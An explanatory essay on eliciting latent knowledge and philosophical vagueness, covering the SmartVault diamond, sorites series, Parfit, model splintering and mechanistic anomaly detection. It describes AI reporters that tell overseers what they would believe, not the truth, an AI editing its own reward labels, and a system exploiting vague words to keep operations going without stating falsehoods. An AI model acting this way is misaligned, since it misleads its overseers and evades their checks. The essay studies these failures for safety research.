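# Gradual drift into situations where human questions have no determinate answer

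## Why does it matter whether a question about the world has a determinate answer?

A question about the world has a determinate answer when the facts and the meanings of its words settle it, whether or not anyone knows the answer. For example, there is usually a determinate answer to whether a particular patient is alive, and a doctor can find it by examining the patient. Other questions remain unsettled even when all the facts are known. Philosophers call this vagueness and have studied it since the ancient Greeks asked how many grains of sand make a heap. The distinction matters in AI safety because of one proposal for overseeing systems that know far more than the people in charge of them.

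The proposal belongs to research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about the world, including what its human questioners cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and suggested that a restricted form, narrow elicitation, might be enough for safety. Narrow elicitation requires the AI to answer honestly only those questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous right answer, such as whether they are alive and safe. This suggestion depends on an assumption about the world more than about the AI, which is that such questions will keep having clear answers as long as the world is going well. The determinate region is the set of states in which the questions people care about have determinate answers. Drift is movement out of that region by many steps, none of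 which looks like the step that leaves it.

### Unknown, ambiguous and borderline

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science pairs the claim that Mary has eleven siblings with the claim that she has *many* siblings. Whether she has eleven has a definite answer even before anyone counts them, and counting would reveal it. But a complete count can leave it just as unclear whether she has many.

Ambiguity is a fault in the wording. A woman whose only son is forty may hesitate when asked whether she has a child, because "child" can mean offspring of any age or only offspring who are still young. The person asking can clear this up by saying which he meant.

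A borderline case is one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the ordinary facts are known. The standard example is height. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him to the millimetre and agreeing to compare him with other men of his country does not help settle whether he is tall.

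Someone better informed can supply an unknown answer, and the speaker can clarify an ambiguous question. Neither can settle a borderline case. The speaker may announce that by "child" he will mean anyone under eighteen, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the word did not already have that meaning, so he has changed the subject and not answered the original question. This limits how far a very knowledgeable AI can serve as a source of answers, since knowing more facts helps only when the answer exists but is unknown.

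People easily mistake a question that is hard to answer for one that has no determinate answer. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres and check whether the result exceeds 30. This settles some cases, and a better chart settles some of the rest. A case is borderline in the absolute sense that concerns philosophers only when no possible method would decide it. "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds unanswerable, but an anatomist can find the place by following the rib cage to its end. An AI that answered "unclear" whenever a question looked hard would miss many answers that can be found.

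Writers on AI often say "ambiguous" where a philosopher would say "borderline", as Christiano and his co-authors do in the passage most central to this subject. This usage has some precedent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are very close together. "Tall", for example, could mean "taller than 185 cm" or "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated.

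The other complication is that some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary which nobody can locate, so that there really is a last day of childhood. On their view, borderline questions have determinate answers that we do not know. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of the view, says the boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word, and he compares its unpredictability to that of the weather in the long run. This is reason to doubt that even a sufficiently powerful AI could find the boundary. Epistemicism is controversial, but the dispute matters little for oversight, because a human who has to check an answer cannot use a boundary that no human can locate.

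### The guarded diamond

Christiano and his co-authors study the problem using a hypothetical vault, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The vault is full of sensors and actuators that no human knows how to operate well, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos and judge which outcomes look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted score.

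The weakness is that people are scoring a picture of the diamond. A sequence of actions too complicated for anyone to follow might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the plainest example, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real one. The human sees a diamond and approves. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, and they dislike the prospect of having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

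The predictor's internal computation is a more promising place to look. To predict correctly that the picture will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must represent the photograph on the lens somewhere in that computation. To extract this information, the designers add a *reporter*, a second output attached to the same computation, and train it to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

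Training the reporter requires questions with known answers, and the obvious source is easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, and the reporter gets a reward for agreeing with them. The hope is that the reporter will keep giving true answers when a strong AI does things nobody can follow.

It may not, because at least two quite different reporters pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* ignores most of the predictor's picture. It computes what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

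Assuming the predictor has got the facts right, the translator gives the true answer in case *x*, written *T(x)*, while the simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video, written *H(x)*. Careful trainers use only cases in which people are right, so *H(x) = T(x)* throughout the training set. Both reporters then get the same score, and nothing in the data favours the translator, which is the honest one. They give different answers only later, in the cases that matter, where the camera shows a diamond and there is none. If the training set contains even one human error, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces the error.

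The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty in its announcement as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report considers several remedies, including richer data and penalties for slow or complicated reporters, and gives a counterexample to each. The authors still expected significant progress by the end of 2022, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution.

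### What the 2026 theorem settles

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) made the central worry a theorem. It restates the problem using causal influence diagrams, graphs that show how the variables in an environment affect one another and which of them an agent or its trainers can observe. A variable the trainers cannot observe is latent for them. In the paper's running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports do not cover whether the sun shone, so no reward can depend on it directly.

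They define honesty exactly. Asked about a variable *Y*, an agent with observations *o* answers honestly if and only if it gives a value *y* such that, by its own model of the world,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*.

An honest answer is the agent's best guess, which may be false. If the agent is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are true, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. But this only works for answers that somebody can check.

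One result is that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that stays optimal under all changes of circumstance dishonestly reports what the evaluator would believe. A second result is that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents may still produce one that reports what the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second result with a model trained to say whether pieces of code are correct, using examples that an engineer has labeled without error. "Predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say" are both perfect strategies on those examples, but they give different answers when someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot.

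So no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce an honest agent, and it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they name such methods as a direction for further work.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the human and the AI share one set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Each variable always has some value, so the formalism allows no borderline cases. For example, the sun either shone or it did not. If "unclear" were added as a further value, there would still have to be a fact about exactly where "unclear" begins. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge the gap and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds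 to nothing in one's model of the world. Their result shows that honesty is hard to secure even when every question has a determinate answer. What happens to an honest AI when questions stop having determinate answers is a separate problem, and fully solving the first would not solve it.

### Why narrow elicitation might be enough

Christiano and his co-authors deliberately left out unclear questions. Narrow elicitation covers questions that already mean something to the person asking, in situations where someone who understood what was happening would find the right answer unambiguous. The AI does not have to teach people new concepts. If it builds a strawberry atom by atom, it does not have to decide whether the result is really a strawberry. Christiano and his co-authors also let the AI attribute to chance any important events that are entirely beyond human understanding, where "chance"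 means whatever the human treats as noise in their own picture of the world.

This may be enough, according to one argument, even though it seems to give up a great deal. Roughly, the argument is that getting a good future is a lot like guarding the diamond. People do not have to decide today what they ultimately want if AI systems keep them safe and give them room to grow wiser, because they can leave the hard questions to their future selves. For that, the AI must be honest about basic matters such as whether people are alive, healthy and free from interference. The argument holds that these questions do not become unclear in a world that is going well. Once it is ambiguous whether humans are alive, healthy or happy, Christiano and colleagues write, "something has already gone wrong". On this view, an AI that cannot give correct answers once these matters have become ambiguous has not failed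 at anything it was asked to do.

The claim is that if things are going well, the basic questions have determinate answers. It follows that if they lack determinate answers, things are not going well. Determinate answers do not guarantee that things are going well, since the answers would also be determinate in a world where everyone was plainly dead.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says there is a "good chance" that narrow elicitation is enough. It adds that researchers should start with the narrow problem anyway, since every known method already fails on cases where nothing is unclear. That seems a sound reason for choosing a research problem, whether or not narrow elicitation is enough, but it gives no assurance about what happens once the problem is solved and people begin to rely on the answers.

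### A limit and an alarm

On this argument, the loss of determinate answers limits what the AI has to answer. It also serves as an alarm if basic questions become unclear only after something has gone wrong. The word "alarm" does not appear in the paper, but without something of the kind the argument offers little reassurance, because excusing an AI from answering in a ruined world does not help the people living there unless somebody notices the trouble in time.

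The proposed training would not obviously alert people when a question stops having a determinate answer. To make the reporter's score forgiving of arbitrary differences between human judges, the proposal is to compare each answer *A* with an alternative *A′* and assign a loss of 1 if *A* is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. In a borderline case, "yes, they are healthy" is not unambiguously worse than "no, they are not", so a reporter that kept answering "yes" throughout the unclear stretch would incur no loss. A judge who recognised the case as borderline might mark "yes" as worse than "that is unclear", but such comparisons would seldom come up in training because people are meant to ask only questions they think they can answer unambiguously.

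One remedy is to give the reporter a third answer. A commenter proposed this in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, which replies to the 2021 report and explores what would follow if someone solved the problem. The commenter argued that the reporter could say "ambiguous" whenever it cannot classify a case, such as a diamond taken apart molecule by molecule and put together again. A planner that looks for plans with a clear "yes, the diamond is safe" would then steer towards futures where the answer is clear. Nobody would have to sort every arrangement of molecules into persons and non-persons to avoid futures in which people burn.

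A second commenter thought that a system could learn from the easy training cases when to stop extending a word to new ones, without much further understanding of human values. The reply described a robot surgeon with a plan that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog will starve because its reversed biochemistry cannot use any food on Earth. Ideally, a system asked whether this dog is healthy would refuse to answer, or at least hesitate. But moving or rotating a dog is also a simple geometrical change, and it is harmless, as is reflecting a diamond. According to the reply, a system therefore has to know what people care about in dogs and in diamonds to recognize which changes leave it unclear whether a word still applies. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues more generally that when people meet something very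 new, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on their values, which a set of purely factual questions and answers leaves out.

The dog is an imperfect example, because "will it be able to eat?" has a clear answer and a careful owner might think to ask. The second commenter granted that such cases may have no clear answer, but thought that any set of training cases must be surrounded by a wider set that definitely doesn't go too far, and that a cautious system could stay within it. That may well be right, and it would make the third answer workable for large, sudden changes, where the difference from familiar cases is big enough to notice.

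Gradual change makes it harder to use the loss of clear answers to basic questions as a warning that something has gone wrong. Nobody can say at which minute twilight begins, and most borderline regions seem to have similarly unclear edges. Suppose the health of a population became unclear through a sorites series (a run of cases from a clear instance of a word to a clear non-instance, by differences that each seem too small to matter). There would be no evident moment to raise the warning. People might notice the change only when it was far along and perhaps irreversible, or might never notice it if they compared each state only with the one before. The warning could also be false, if basic questions turn out to lose their clear answers in worlds where nothing has gone wrong.

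### Three routes out

The world could leave the determinate region in at least three ways, and they differ in who is doing the moving.

An AI's own series of actions may gradually lead to a situation where a human question has no determinate answer. Suppose a medical AI replaces its patients' failing tissue a little at a time, and before each operation an honest reporter correctly says that the patient will come through it alive and well. No single operation need deceive anyone, and the reporter need not be a human simulator. Any problem would come from the combined effect of the operations.

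Even if an AI takes no doubtful step itself, other actors may move the world into a situation where human questions have no determinate answer. Christiano and colleagues consider an adversary who chooses actions to push people's thinking, over years, in a direction they would never flag as manipulation. In their example, a ten-second advertisement leaves its viewer devoted to paperclips five years later. They say narrow elicitation can't detect such influence, because it allows the reporter to describe a clever plan that works for incomprehensible reasons as noise.

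Ordinary technology may also lead people into such situations without anyone intending it. The report gives the example of an atmosphere slightly different from the one to which humans are adapted. People who breathe it have no immediate symptoms, but their behavior goes wrong too slowly for an observer to notice. The report treats this as a general challenge for humanity under accelerating technological change, rather than a problem of alignment as such. New conditions are also likely to raise questions that our words are too imprecise to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people leave the criteria for a word undeveloped where they have never needed to decide whether it applies, and nobody has needed to decide about situations that have not yet arisen.

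## How can a series of clear changes end in an unclear state?

A change is clear when everyone can say exactly what happened, and a state is clear when the question people want to ask about it still has a determinate answer. Clear changes from a clear starting point need not lead to a clear state, unlike correct entries in an account book, which lead to a correct balance. This is because knowing exactly what someone did to a thing does not always settle which words apply to it afterwards. During gradual drift, an overseer can therefore check every change, find nothing hidden or misdescribed, and still arrive at a state where the question has no determinate answer.

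Suppose Ann has a slow brain disease. Her surgeons divide her brain into 100 parts and replace one part a week with a device that does the same work. The hospital keeps perfect records, open to anyone, of which part the surgeons remove each week and how the new device behaves. Each week her family asks an honest AI, which has read all the records, whether Ann is still alive. Before the first operation, she obviously is. After the hundredth, someone in the hospital bed talks like Ann and remembers her childhood, but has no living tissue in her skull. Some people would say that Ann has survived, and others that she died somewhere along the way and a machine now moves her body. Suppose for the moment that she did die.

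### One hundred small steps

Write A(*k*) for "Ann is alive after *k* replacements". The sorites argument that she survives all of them has 101 premises:

- A(0).
- If A(0), then A(1).
- If A(1), then A(2).
- And so on, up to: if A(99), then A(100).

The argument reaches the conclusion A(100) by using only one rule of logic a hundred times, the rule that "p" and "if p, then q" together yield "q".

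All the conditional premises are instances of the tolerance principle: if the answer is yes in week *k*, it is yes in week *k* + 1. The philosopher Crispin Wright introduced the word "tolerance" for the supposed tendency of vague words to keep applying across very small differences. The principle is easy to believe in Ann's case because replacing a hundredth of a brain with a device seems too small a change to kill anybody, and she feels no different when she wakes up.

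If Ann is dead at the end, her weeks form a sorites series for "alive". The premises then look true and the reasoning looks valid, but the conclusion is false.

The argument also works in reverse. If Ann is not alive after 100 replacements, and one part more or less cannot make the difference, then she was not alive after 99, or after 98, and so on back to the day before the first operation. Tolerance can therefore be used to argue both that Ann never died and that she was never alive. But rejecting tolerance is uncomfortable too. If Ann is alive at 0 replacements and not alive at 100, there must be a smallest number at which she is not alive, and hardly anyone believes that one particular device killed her.

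The AI's weekly interview resembles what philosophers call a forced march, in which a competent speaker has to classify each case in the series in turn. After answering "yes" in week 40, the AI faces a nearly identical patient in week 41 and has no fact that would justify a different answer. Ann's family must also decide each week whether to consent to another operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry quotes Dorothy Edgington on two everyday versions of this kind of decision: an unwelcome task that can always be done just as well tomorrow, and a dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate will make.

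### What is true in the middle weeks?

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong in the argument, and their answers have different consequences for an AI that has to say something in week 50. To compare them, assume that Ann is clearly alive up to week 20 and clearly not alive from week 80. (These limits are too neat, since the unclear stretch would itself begin and end unclearly.)

Epistemicists hold that exactly one of the conditionals is false. If it is the one from week 47 to week 48, then Ann is alive in week 47 but not in week 48, and the AI may be unable to find this out even if it knows every fact about her brain. Timothy Williamson argues that this kind of knowledge needs a margin for error. We can know that Ann is alive in a given week only if she would also be alive in weeks that differ very slightly from it. A confident "yes" in week 47 would be right only by luck, because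 the same answer a week later would be wrong.

The AI can still have a best guess, which is all it needs to be honest under the definition Friedl and colleagues use. If it thinks Ann's last week alive is equally likely to be any of the sixty from 20 to 79, the probability that she is alive in any week *k* in that range is (80 − *k*)/60, or about 52% in week 49 and 48% in week 51. Its one-word answer would switch from "yes" to "no" around week 50, although nothing remarkable happened to Ann then. An overseer would learn much more from the probability than from the one-word answer.

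Even defenders of epistemicism grant that it is hard to believe. Diana Raffman objects that it explains unknowable boundaries by an unknowable function of unknowable patterns of word use.

**Supervaluationists** think that nobody has ever given "alive" a meaning exact enough to fix the week when Ann stops being alive. Many exact meanings would fit how people already use the word, such as "alive with at most 35 devices" or "alive with at most 62". A sentence is true if it is true on all of these meanings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If the acceptable limits run from 20 devices to 79, "Ann is alive" is true up to week 20, false from week 80, and neither in between.

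The conditional "if Ann was alive in week 47, she was alive in week 48" fails only on the sharpening that sets the limit at week 47, so it is not quite true, but it is not false either. The general tolerance principle is false, because every sharpening sets a limit somewhere. So there was a last week in which Ann was alive, but it is not true of any particular week that it was the last.

An AI that answered on this basis would sound evasive. In week 50 it would agree that Ann is either alive or not alive, because that holds on every sharpening, and then decline to say which. Afterwards it would agree that there was a last week in which she lived, but decline to name it. Someone who knew the week and wanted to conceal it could give the same answers. The AI could try to explain the logic, but critics find it odd that "there was a last week" could be true when it isn't true of any particular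 week that it was the last. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, accepts this oddity because she thinks the theory does better overall.

**Degrees of truth.** Others hold that "Ann is alive" becomes gradually less true. Suppose it loses 0.01 with each device, so that its value in week *k* is *v*(*k*) = 1 − *k*/100. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, on which many of these theories draw, a conditional loses as much truth as there is between its first half and its second:

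*v*(if p, then q) = min(1, 1 − *v*(p) + *v*(q)).

Each of the hundred conditionals then has the value 0.99, which guarantees only that next week's sentence is at most 0.01 less true than this week's. After ten steps, the sentence is guaranteed to be at least 0.90 true, but after a hundred no guarantee remains, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. The conclusion is completely false even though every premise is very nearly true.

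Degree theorists disagree about whether the problem lies in the premises or the reasoning. If validity only requires that completely true premises guarantee a completely true conclusion, this argument is valid, but its conditional premises are not completely true. Kenton Machina proposes a stricter test, which requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the least true premise. The argument fails this test because every premise has a value of at least 0.99 and the conclusion has a value of 0.

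This theory is the most attractive one for oversight, because an AI that reported 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 would let Ann's family see a decline that a series of yeses hides. But no one can say why week 53 should get 0.47 rather than 0.52, and some cases may have no order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue and brightness, where neither may be redder than the other. Similarly, if Ann could have either a damaged memory and her old temperament or an intact memory and a changed temperament, neither may be "more alive" than the other. The family might also mistake the number for a probability. If a patient behind a closed door has a 50% chance of being alive, someone can open the door and check, but when "Ann is alive" is half true, there is nothing further to find out.

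On Raffman's own theory, someone who works down a series of ages from 90 to 50 has to stop saying "old" somewhere, but the exact place is arbitrary, and stopping at 70, 67 or 65 would not be a mistake. If "alive" works this way, one AI might stop saying that Ann is alive after week 45 and another after week 60, and their disagreement would not be evidence that either was lying. But a system with some reason to keep the operations going could abuse this freedom by always choosing the latest permissible stopping place, and it would never have to say anything false.

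Raffman also argues that the tolerance principle is so convincing because people confuse it with something true, which is that two neighboring cases deserve the same verdict when someone considers them *together*. Delia Graff Fara, an epistemicist, similarly argues that the boundary of a vague word moves with the speaker's interests, and is never between the two cases the speaker is comparing, because telling them apart would take too much effort. So the family could compare any week with the next and find no difference that matters, even though they would find one between week 5 and week 85.

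A few philosophers accept the argument and conclude that vague words such as "heap" apply to nothing. If that were also true of "alive", the correct answer to "are people alive?" would always have been no, and narrow elicitation would be useless from the start. On all the other theories above, the tolerance principle is not completely true. An AI that says "yes" this week only because it said "yes" last week is therefore relying on a bad rule, even though each use of the rule looks harmless.

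### Parfit's empty question

One way to avoid the paradox is to accept its conclusion that Ann survives all hundred operations. Derek Parfit describes cases that rule out this response in *The Unimportance of Identity*. In his Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some percentage of a person's cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. The cases range from replacing nothing to destroying the whole body and building a replica. Some people believe that even the replica is the original person, so Parfit adds the Combined Spectrum, in which the new cells are not exact duplicates. The more cells the surgeons replace, the less the resulting person resembles the original, and at the far end they have made a replica of Greta Garbo. If Ann's devices worked this way, the patient in the final week would remember making films in Hollywood. She would clearly not be Ann, and on any view there would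 be cases in between where we could not say whether she was Ann.

Parfit's cases are alternatives to one another, whereas Ann goes through hers in order, which can matter. He also imagines surgeons who replace a hundredth of a brain with duplicate cells in each of a hundred operations. If personal identity depends on keeping the same brain, the patient survives, because a brain can outlast its cells as a ship can outlast its planks. On the same view, if the surgeons took out all the old parts before putting in any new ones, the original brain would be gone and the patient would have died. The same duplicate cells end up in the same skull either way, and Parfit finds it incredible that the patient's survival could depend on the order of the work.

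Parfit finds it hard to believe that there is a sharp borderline somewhere in the Physical Spectrum. He also thinks nobody could discover one if it existed, because each resulting person would be exactly like the original and so would be inclined to believe that he was the original. Ann's word is equally weak evidence, because devices that do what her brain did will produce a patient who sincerely says "I'm still Ann", whether or not she is.

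Parfit infers that in some of these cases "would that person be me?" has no answer. He also calls the question *empty*, meaning that we could know the full truth about what happened without answering it. His reason is that a person's existence over time consists in other facts, about the body and about psychological connections such as memory. Once we know those facts, "yes" and "no" are two descriptions of the same course of events rather than different possibilities. He compares the question to asking whether he still has the same audio system after replacing half the components. A court could rule that a person survives if surgeons replace less than half the body, but it would be choosing that threshold rather than discovering it.

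On this view, the most useful answer an AI could give in week 50 is that half of Ann's brain is now devices, that she remembers her wedding, and that the remaining question is about words. This view also casts doubt on the claim that something has already gone wrong by the time it is ambiguous whether people are alive. Parfit thinks that most of what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which Ann could keep through every operation. In that case, she would have lost little of importance by the time "Is Ann alive?" had no answer.

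Mark Johnston objects that the higher-level fact may be what matters. Ann's family may care that she is alive, and care about her memories and brain because they make this true. He adds that if only the underlying facts could matter, then in a purely physical world only facts about particles could matter, and since particles have no importance in themselves, nothing would matter. Parfit replies that his argument covers only facts that follow from others once we understand the concepts, and facts about people do not follow from facts about particles in this way. That is a fair answer to the charge that nothing would matter, but it does not show that Ann's family would be irrational to want a definite yes when they ask whether she is alive.

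The course notes for Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) contain a further objection. Suppose a later person sees a white room. If it were indeterminate whether I am that person, it would also be indeterminate whether I see the room. According to the objection, whether I see it cannot be indeterminate, so my identity with that person cannot be either. Parfit's response to worries of this kind is that "will I see it?" is just another way of asking whether that person will be me.

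He does not think that every hard question about minds is empty. He finds it incredible that "Is it in great pain?" could be a merely verbal question when asked about a strange creature writhing after an injury. The question of whether the patient in week 60 feels anything may also have a definite answer that nobody knows. An AI that called every question about Ann "borderline" could hide an important unknown fact.

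### When features come apart

A word can also stop applying clearly without a series of small differences. Today a living person has a beating heart, living brain tissue, memories and a character, and these nearly always occur together, so nobody has had to decide which of them "alive" depends on. When some occur without the others, "alive" could mean several things, and past use of the word doesn't determine which.

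Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, calls this "model splintering", meaning that the features and concepts of one model of the world break down in the move to another. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, gives the example of a police AI trained on the old definition of death as the heart stopping. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing many deaths. Before such surgery, a stopped heart went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so the old definition worked. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to shift again if doctors learn to reconstruct brains, which is roughly Ann's situation.

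A simpler case shows why past examples cannot settle the matter. Armstrong, in *"Generalised" models*, uses two imaginary kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, furry, egg-shaped objects that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that do not glow and contain palladium. Then someone finds a red, furry egg that does not glow and contains vanadium. Suppose a classifier scores each object by adding up weights for its rube-like features, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1:

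score = *w*₁(red) + *w*₂(dark) + *w*₃(smooth) + *w*₄(cube) + *w*₅(palladium).

Every ordinary rube scores 1 and every ordinary blegg scores 0, whatever the weights. The new object scores *w*₁ + *w*₂, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Five features with two values each allow 32 combinations, and the familiar objects have only two of them.

Ann could get into the same position in three large steps. On Monday her surgeons replace her whole brain with devices. On Tuesday they move the devices to a computer across town, which controls her body by radio. On Wednesday they cut the link, and a ventilator keeps the body going while the computer goes on talking in Ann's voice. All three changes are easy to describe and impossible to overlook. None of the relevant features is borderline, but judged by heartbeat Ann is alive in the hospital, by brain tissue she is dead, and by memory and character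 she is alive across town.

People can also miss a large change if it doesn't affect the feature they are watching. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes an AI whose reward comes from images of smiling people labeled "happy" and unsmiling people labeled "sad". At first, face and label always agree, so it makes no difference which one earns the reward. Once the AI gains the ability to edit the labels, it can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy", so the word now has two candidate meanings.

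Not every such change leaves a question unanswered. Armstrong places them on a continuum, from a car in a new color, which is clearly still a car, to a change in our basic picture of what exists. The concept of energy had one clear successor when relativity replaced Newton's physics. There were at least two successors to the concept of temperature, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of heat. He also counts the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral idea, although it went far beyond what the writers intended.

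An honest AI can handle splintering more easily than a sorites series in one way, because it can answer a separate question for each candidate: Ann's heart is beating, her brain tissue is gone, her memories survive. Armstrong and his colleagues built a benchmark along these lines, in which an AI that notices features separating must generate several candidates for what its reward could mean. But people cannot list the candidates in advance. A person sees two features in an image of two zeros, one above the other, though AXRP's guest points out that every curve of each digit is a possible feature too. Which features matter depends on which ones later stop occurring together. Listing the candidates also does not settle whether Ann's family should hold a funeral.

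### The slowly replaced diamond

Christiano and colleagues mention a case of gradual replacement in a note to their report. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running away is a central example of undetectable robbery. Slowly replacing the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms, one by one over many years, is a non-central example. The slow swap cannot serve as a counterexample to a training method, because a counterexample requires an unmistakably wrong answer, and a reporter's answer that "the diamond is still there" would not be unmistakably wrong.

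Both mechanisms are at work here. The new atoms are carbon, so the answer to "is there a diamond in the vault?" is yes throughout. "Is it *my* diamond?" used to have the same answer but no longer does, and it loses that answer in tiny steps. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms, so if the degree of truth of "this is my diamond" fell evenly from 1 to 0, each swap would lower it by one part in 10²². Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits and would round each decrease to zero.

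The report also calls model splintering the "other half" of the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, and explicitly leaves it out. For a chair that someone replaces piece by piece, or a strawberry that a machine builds from atoms, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking instead why it looks the way it does.

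## Does asking how things came about restore a clear answer?

Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why a thing looks the way it does. We then don't have to decide whether the slowly replaced diamond is still the same diamond. We can ask instead whether it looks the same because nobody touched it, and that question has a determinate answer, which is no.

The suggestion relies on the fact that faking something takes work. Someone who watches a video of people leading healthy lives assumes a simple causal story, in which the AI met these people's needs, they carried on as usual, and working cameras recorded them. Other histories would produce the same video. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. But a moving picture can show anything, so it will show people eating breakfast only if somebody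 makes it do so. The test is whether the ordinary causal story explains what we see, or whether somebody had to work to make it look that way. An AI only has to admit that the ordinary story is false, without describing the unusual history in detail or in terms people understand.

### The chair and the strawberry

Suppose someone asks at 7:06 whether this is the chair they were sitting on at 7:05. Christiano and colleagues think an AI should answer yes even if it represents the room as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. In human terms, the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation would be clearly false if an intruder had swapped the chair for a matching one. It would be just as false if the intruder had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, although people might then disagree about whether it was the same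 chair.

People disagree about such things even when they all know the history. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues told 2,722 people in 22 countries about a rowboat called Drifter. Its owner replaced every plank over thirty years, kept the old planks, and then built a second boat from them. Of the 2,426 people who passed a comprehension question, 64% said that the repaired boat was Drifter. That share was 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia, while 71% of the Colombian sample chose the boat made of old planks. People on both sides were confident. Yet either side could have explained that the repaired boat looks like the original because the owner kept replacing worn planks with similar ones.

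A strawberry that an AI builds from atoms requires more questions. Its owner can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant. If it did, the owner can ask where the plant came from, since the AI may have made that from scratch too, with the right DNA. An ordinary plant grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on. The questions end at a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange, when there was no doubt about what a strawberry plant was.

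According to one reply under ARC's announcement of the report, ambiguity belongs to particular properties of the world rather than to whole states. Even if the world is full of strange machinery, it can still be clearly true or clearly false that the diamond is sitting there and nothing weird has happened to it. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, worries that this puts sameness "out there in the diamond" when it depends partly on how people think about diamonds. An AI that searches hard enough may find the cases where the details of human thinking matter. The same worry applies to "weird" and "ordinary", which also have borderline cases.

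### Is it for the normal reason?

ARC later built a research program called mechanistic anomaly detection on this idea. As ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes it, researchers would first work out why the AI's predictor normally predicts that a diamond will appear on camera, then check whether the same reason explains its prediction for a new plan. Normally, the image stays the same because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

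Even a replica that matched the original atom for atom would fail this test. A diamond ordinarily keeps its structure because the structure is stable under small disturbances. In the replica's case, somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to leave everything looking the same. The test can therefore reveal a substitution that no inspection of the object would. It should also work on a thief who swaps a few atoms a day, as long as somebody asks about the whole period. He never causes a large disturbance, but the stone is still made of carbon because he kept choosing carbon.

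Nobody can yet run the test reliably. ARC does not have an adequate definition of "explanation". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports detectors that work well on some tasks but not all. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) starts from the problem that people can often check that a network's output is correct but can't tell whether a normal or an anomalous mechanism produced it. Detectors may well improve, but the harder question for gradual drift is what we could learn from a perfect one.

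### Changes made in the open

Suppose surgeons replace Ann's diseased brain with devices, a hundredth at a time. The patient in week 100 talks like Ann because the surgeons installed devices that do what her brain used to do. This explanation is clear and true, but it does not tell her family whether Ann is still alive. They already knew it, since they agreed to the operations.

Failing the test is also a poor warning, because it comes too early. Christiano and colleagues include neurons controlled by tiny computers among the histories that an AI must distinguish from the ordinary one. Their reason is that the person then behaves normally only because someone operates the neurons in a way that imitates normal behavior. Any good brain prosthesis fits that description. Ann fails the test in week 1, when she is plainly alive, and fails it in week 50 for the same reason. If her hospital had refused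 any treatment that made her fail, she would have died of her disease.

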